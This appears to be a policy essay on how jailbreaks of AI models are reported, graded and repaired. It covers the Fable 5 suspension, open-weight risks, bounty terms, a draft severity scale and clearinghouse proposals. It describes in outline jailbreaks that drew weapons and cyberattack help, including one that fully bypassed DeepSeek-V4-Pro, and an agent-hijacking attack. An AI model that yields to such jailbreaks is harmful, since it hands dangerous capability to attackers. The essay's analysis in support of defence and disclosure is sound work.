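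Most of the outside security experts who spoke publicly agreed with Anthropic about the severity. Katie Moussouris, a pioneer of bug bounties, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, though most of the others apparently hadn't seen the evidence. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she described the behaviour as ordinary defensive work and called the export controls misguided. Dozens of security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

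Anthropic's main evidence was that weaker models could match the reported results. But Moussouris wrote that the Amazon researchers had used code with publicly known flaws and code with flaws they had planted. Weaker models might well find those flaws. The more worrying possibility was that the same technique would get Fable 5 to find flaws that only a Mythos-class model could find.

The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, proposed an experiment to test the government's fear about Fable 5. Testers would take valuable, unpatched software in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who didn't know where the flaw was would try to exploit the software using Fable 5 and the reported technique, while others tried with the weaker models. If the person using Fable 5 did no better, the fear would look much less justified. This is a fairer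 test than asking several models to find the same easy flaws.

Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would make the model worse for defence. Anthropic's new classifier did block the specific technique, so her first prediction was too strong unless "meaningfully" means without harming defenders. Her second prediction was more accurate. Anthropic admitted that the classifier flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests, and Moussouris complained in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that these requests now went to the weaker Opus 4.8. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor her article gives the increase in false positives, so the harm to defenders is hard to judge.

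### What follows from the suspension

The red teams had looked mainly for universal jailbreaks, and Amazon found a narrow one, so its report doesn't show that the earlier testing had failed. The case shows that thousands of hours of testing without finding a universal jailbreak can't rule out a bypass that worries a government two days after launch. A developer needs to decide before release how it will respond to smaller findings, and preferably agree on this with the authorities. Anthropic and several partners began drafting a shared severity scale only after this case.

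The case is also poor evidence of how quickly a developer can repair a safeguard. The 18 days between the directive and the end of the controls included negotiations and a joint review of the evidence as well as work on the classifier, so comparing them with Sangfor's 16 to 24 hours would be misleading. The 99% figure does not show that the repair was broad, because it covers only the technique in Amazon's report.

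The suspension ended public exposure to the bypass after about three days. Exposure would have lasted about three weeks if Fable 5 had stayed online until the date it was restored. In the formula, a shutdown replaces the repair time R with the much shorter time needed to switch the model off, but it adds the losses from the outage. If Anthropic was right about the severity, h was close to zero and the shutdown did almost nothing but harm. A few weeks without the model might have been justified if the technique had opened up Mythos-level hacking.

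Even then, an export control was a clumsy way to deal with a flaw in a safeguard. It also covered Mythos 5, which had gone to vetted defenders with some of the same safeguards removed. Nextgov reported that the National Security Agency was among the users affected. The shutdown also cut short 0DIN's testing, which might have found further flaws.

Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the directive. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the department's undersecretary for export controls, told a congressional committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). This does not prove that the directive was wrong, but a slower and more open review could have tested whether the technique worked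 on harder targets before millions of people lost access.

### When nobody can patch the model

Anthropic could change Fable 5's safeguards, or switch the model off, because it ran on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. The developer of an open-weight model can release a safer version, but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded or make their owners update them. It also can't monitor what people do with those copies, so it may never learn of an attack.

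Testing before release is worth far more when the developer can't patch the model afterwards, whatever the exact figures. In the invented example, suppose people keep using a downloaded model for two years and attackers cause the same $10,000 of harm a day. The total harm is $7.3 million, compared with $250,000 for a model that the developer can patch. Testing that catches half of such flaws before release would save $3.65 million on average for the downloaded model and $125,000 for the patchable one.

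DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, missed an easy opportunity of this kind. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reported FAR.AI's tests of the company's open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model refused every harmful request that the testers made directly, but a jailbreak posted on social media for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, still worked unchanged. The jailbreak succeeded on 100% of the harmful requests, which covered weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, and the model kept nearly all its normal ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

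Struppek and colleagues estimate that the attack took about 15 minutes of effort. DeepSeek could have found the problem before release with a simple regression test. The researchers attacked the model through DeepSeek's online service, where the company can still add classifiers or block accounts. Those measures wouldn't apply to copies that people had already downloaded.

Better testing against jailbreaks would not be enough to make an open-weight model safe, because attackers can usually remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it. The developer therefore has to assess what the model could do without safeguards. If any of its abilities are too dangerous, the developer can try to remove them before release or keep the parameters private.

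If attackers can download an open-weight model that hacks as well as Fable 5, stricter safeguards on Fable 5 will mostly inconvenience its legitimate users. Moussouris made this argument in June, predicting that many foreign and open-weight models would match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. Her prediction may have been too confident, and even a few months' delay gives defenders time to find and fix flaws in their own software. Safeguards on the strongest closed models are therefore still worth repairing, but some repairs will lose much of their value as open-weight models catch up.

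## How flaws found after release are reported, graded and repaired

Once a model is public, outside researchers find flaws that the developer's own testers missed. Their reports can get a flaw fixed sooner, because the developer doesn't have to notice the misuse by itself. But a report has to reach people who can repair the safeguards and will take it seriously, and jailbreak reports often don't. The researcher may then have to choose between never disclosing the flaw and posting a working attack online.

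### How software researchers report flaws

Software companies faced this problem decades ago and settled on coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the company privately and keeps quiet for a limited period, traditionally a few months, while the company writes a fix. The researcher can then publish.

A go-between helps when a flaw affects several companies or one of them doesn't respond. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has filled this role since 1988. It accepts reports, coordinates fixes among the affected companies, and helps publish advisories once the fixes are out. This arrangement prevents any single company from suppressing a finding indefinitely.

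Anthropic takes part in this system as a finder, since its models discover flaws in other organisations' software. It will soon give those organisations much less time, according to Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*:

| Event | Current limit | For reports from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic discloses a serious flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
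| Anthropic discloses any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator if nobody replies | 30 days | 15 days |
| Anthropic releases full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |

Anthropic's reason is that when one AI model has found a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so secrecy protects users for less time. It will still negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure.

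Jailbreaks differ from software flaws in ways that justify some extra secrecy. Customers need to know about a software patch because they usually have to install it themselves, whereas the developer of a hosted model can change the safeguards for everyone at once. A narrow repair may also leave similar attacks working, and a detailed description of the old attack would help people find those attacks. But Anthropic's argument about rediscovery also applies to jailbreaks.

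### Where a jailbreak report can go

The available routes depend on the developer and the kind of harm:

| Developer and subject | Who can report | When the researcher may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological bounty | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a repair |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | Once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic |
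| OpenAI, biological bounty | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | The NDA covers all findings |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI | No disclosure programme for jailbreaks | No agreed process |

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, more than double the top reward in the 2024 test of its prototype classifiers. The jailbreak must get past Anthropic's classifiers and draw detailed answers to a set of biological questions. Anthropic sets each reward using an internal rubric. The programme runs all year through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties, and participants get free access to a model with the same classifiers as Anthropic's most advanced public model.

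Participants may tell people that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to reveal anything else of substance, including jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic may keep, share and publish whatever participants submit.

OpenAI's terms are similarly broad. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote them as covering "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications". When OpenAI offered a bounty for flaws in GPT-5.5's biological safeguards, commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, complained that participants would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their submissions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want bounty programmes to stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm, instead of running for a month or two and testing one product or type of attack.

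Anthropic created its cyber programme after the US government forced the suspension of Fable 5. The programme pays nothing, but it requires no NDA and lets researchers report the same jailbreak to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think these terms are so much more open than the biological ones more because of government pressure than because of the severity of the risk. They may be right, but a better reason for some of the difference is that defenders can patch a software flaw that a jailbroken model has revealed, whereas nobody can protect people against a pathogen overnight. That justifies keeping dangerous answers secret permanently, but it doesn't justify hiding the fact that a jailbreak once existed.

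People who report ordinary software flaws get better treatment than people who report jailbreaks. In the May 2026 version of its security bounty, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of software flaws within three business days and not to take legal action over good-faith research. It also supports researchers' right to publish once they have agreed on the timing with the company. The programme excludes jailbreaks and gives an email address for reporting them instead. Jailbreak researchers need legal protection at least as much, because trying to get harmful answers out of a model normally breaks the developer's usage rules.

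### What the critics want changed

Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers including OpenAI. Both have to use the system they are criticizing, so they know it well but are hardly neutral.

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for building a chemical weapon. The company sent only an automated reply. The pair also tried two of Google's built-in reporting tools. One lets users mark a response as unsafe, but they get no acknowledgement and have no way to follow up. The other is a form for reporting illegal content, which carries a warning that Google may take no action. Neither tool has a place to describe a technique that works across many requests.

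Google has defended leaving jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme by saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues came close to this in 2024, on models that are now old. Google has a point about underlying weaknesses, since OpenAI could block the particular jailbreaks AISI had found in GPT-5.6 without removing whatever made them possible. But this is a poor reason to turn reports away, because a developer needs to know that a weakness exists even if fixing it takes a year.

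Legal risk may also discourage developers from answering reports. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company's own records of its models' dangers could help someone sue it for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this gives developers a reason to ignore reports, but they have no direct evidence that any developer has stayed silent for this reason.

Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for reporting universal jailbreaks for biological weapons, so the claim that people outside the bounties have nowhere safe to send one is too strong in Anthropic's case. The form is still much weaker than a programme that promises a reply and a decision.

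Nobody in this dispute wants researchers to post working attacks on a model before its developer has fixed the flaws they exploit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave themselves cite reports that Boko Haram, a Nigerian terrorist group, trains members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks. They would let NDAs keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, as long as researchers could describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. They would also add exceptions so that researchers could report flaws to governments and other affected developers. These changes would remove little of the protection the NDAs now give the public.

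The complaint about grading is harder to resolve, because developers like to announce that their models withstood expert attack and so have an incentive to rate a successful jailbreak as minor. In Gleave's experience at FAR.AI, developers listen but dispute the severity, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act.

However, developers have evidence that outsiders lack. SecurityWeek reported on Anthropic's review of a publicly posted jailbreak of Fable 5. The company concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. An outside judge would have struggled to establish which outputs came from Fable 5 without Anthropic's records. The developer therefore has to take part in the grading, but it shouldn't decide the grade alone.

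### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

A shared scale would at least make these disputes easier to follow. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a mathematical proof by the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of safeguards can stop every possible attack. Developers will therefore always have more reports coming in, so they need a consistent way to decide which ones to handle first.

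At the start of July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What lowers the score | What raises the score |
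|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already do the same with other tools | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

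Capability gain concerns hacking expertise, while ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models. A jailbreak that takes a language model expert a week to operate might still give a professional hacker a new capability.

The assessors add up the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. But if the capability gain is zero, they stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy or widespread it is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while a harmless example of a database attack from common tutorials is CJS-0.

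Assessors can raise the provisional level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they can't lower it. They need this discretion because a total can hide an extreme score. Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to find one unknown, critical flaw in software that millions of companies use, and the researcher tells only the developer. The jailbreak would score zero for both breadth and discoverability, so its total might look modest even though the flaw could cause enormous damage. The draft allows a higher level in such a case. It also does so if the developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other unrepaired flaws.

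The rule against lowering a level stops a developer from reducing it after adding up the scores. It does little to prevent lenient self-grading, because a developer can still choose lower scores in the first place.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging tool. If someone had jailbroken an AI model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the attacker would have gained a great deal and the jailbreak would have received a high level. A jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell today is CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw and the capability gain is therefore zero.

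It makes sense to grade a jailbreak by what an attacker gains over using other tools, but its level can then fall without any repair because those tools have caught up. A published level therefore needs a date and a list of the tools that assessors used for comparison. Whether weaker models could do the same was a central question in the dispute over Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5, and the answer depended partly on how difficult the test cases were. The scale gives the two sides common terms for that argument, but settling it still requires testing weaker models on suitably difficult cases.

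A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, even though a criminal may have found it too. Anthropic has cited the growing risk of rediscovery as a reason to shorten its deadlines for software companies. Assessors should be reluctant for the same reason to give a jailbreak a low score merely because one person has kept it confidential.

#### Rival scales and adoption

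In June, the Washington think tank CNAS proposed an axis for depth, which would measure whether a jailbreak works in one exchange, in a long conversation or throughout a long task by an AI agent. Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for this, which seems a real omission because many of the worst cases involve long tasks.

The bug-bounty company 0DIN scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, 25% of the score depends on the share of tested developers the jailbreak affects, and 15% on the share of tested models. Flexibility across subjects and the danger of the outputs count for 30% each. A jailbreak with full marks for flexibility and danger would score 10 if it worked on every model tested, but 6.65 if it worked on one of ten models and one of five developers. Anthropic's scale doesn't count how many developers are affected, though that number matters a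 great deal when deciding whom to warn.

Resilient Cyber compares the CJS scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. CVSS gave people a common language, but organisations misused it to decide what to fix first, even though it doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or how important the affected system is. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing its repair deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS. Organisations could misuse jailbreak scores in the same way, because a given technique is far more dangerous against an agent that controls a company's servers than against a customer-service chatbot.

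Resilient Cyber also objects to AI developers owning the scale that rates their products. It would prefer an independent body to own it, such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit that is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The writer is a founding member of that project, but the objection is still sound.

In late November 2026, Anthropic's page still described the CJS scale as an early draft. There has been no public sign of a revised version or of formal adoption by another developer.

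### A flaw repaired within a day

Reporting a flaw can lead to a quick repair. In 2025, CAISI testers attacked ChatGPT Agent by combining software flaws with agent hijacking, and they used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. They reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Several things probably made the repair so fast. CAISI had studied the product before its release and already worked with OpenAI, so it didn't have to search for someone who would read the report. It could demonstrate a complete attack, which made the severity hard to dispute. The attack also depended on conventional software flaws, which engineers can often correct without retraining a model.

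OpenAI described the case publicly in September 2025, about two months after the work with CAISI. Its account explains what an attacker could have done but doesn't give enough detail to repeat the attack. This is close to what coordinated disclosure is supposed to achieve, but the arrangement was voluntary and a government agency reported the flaw. Barton-Cooper had only an email address to which he could send his evidence about a chemical weapon.

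### Building a go-between for AI

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading rubrics in enough detail for an expert to apply them. Researchers could appeal a grade to an independent expert. If the developer overruled that expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision, which would appear in published statistics.

For the longer term, they propose a clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. A researcher would submit a jailbreak once, after an identity check. The clearinghouse would grade it against a standard rubric, then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Everyone would keep it confidential while the developers made repairs. The researcher could then publish the jailbreak and would receive a reward from a fund the developers paid into. The clearinghouse would also publish how often each model was jailbroken, how severely,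 and how long the repairs took.

The proposal would solve a problem with the current rules, under which someone who submits a biological jailbreak to Anthropic's bounty may not be allowed to tell a rival whose model has the same weakness. By contrast, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers its ordinary software, asks researchers who find a flaw in several AI services to report it separately to each organisation. The restriction matters most for the most dangerous jailbreaks, which work on many companies' models.

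A clearinghouse would hold working attacks on the world's most capable models, which criminals and foreign governments would want to steal. If developers funded it, it might hesitate to embarrass them. Keeping flaws secret for a time also protects open-weight models less, since nobody can repair the downloaded copies.

CNAS would give the job to the US government instead. Under its proposal, CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) would receive jailbreaks, reproduce them, test variants on other companies' models, grade the jailbreaks and authorise publication. They would also meet developers every month to review whether attackers or defenders were ahead. A government body could get developers' attention more easily than a charity. But the NSA also gathers foreign intelligence, so it might sometimes prefer to keep a useful attack secret.

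Parts of a clearinghouse already exist. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's coordination process. The tool is at an early stage and works only if developers respond. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an agreement that lets members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to disclose how much its members use the agreement. Without that disclosure, outsiders can't tell whether a jailbreak reported to one member reaches the others.

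### How reports improve the next model

A good flaw report is useful long after the first repair, for regression tests and for training classifiers. OpenAI used universal jailbreaks that AISI had found to improve its biological monitoring and to measure the improvement. Using the same attacks for both is efficient, but it probably makes the repair look better than it would against an unfamiliar attack.

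Developers can also ask for reports before a safeguard reaches customers. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited researchers to attack an updated classifier system that the company had not yet deployed. 0DIN keeps jailbreaks from its own bounty programme and tries them on each new model. Hall's count for Fable 5 came from this testing.

When a jailbreak stays secret, only the developer that received it can test new models against it. Other developers may release models with the same weakness, and outsiders can't check whether a repair worked. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relays a complaint from a researcher who had worked with CERT staff at Carnegie Mellon. The researcher had reported two jailbreaks of Claude, which Anthropic marked "resolved", but months later the same prompts for one of them still worked. The account is secondhand and gives only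 the researcher's side, and "resolved" may have meant only that Anthropic had closed the report. If the account is accurate, though, a simple regression test would have caught the problem, which became public only because the researcher was free to talk about it.

Secrecy also slows research. After Anthropic described the many-shot jailbreaking attack in a 2024 publication, other researchers could test new fixes and challenge the company's explanation of the attack. Under the current terms of Anthropic's biological bounty, an outsider who submitted a similar discovery would need the company's permission to publish it.
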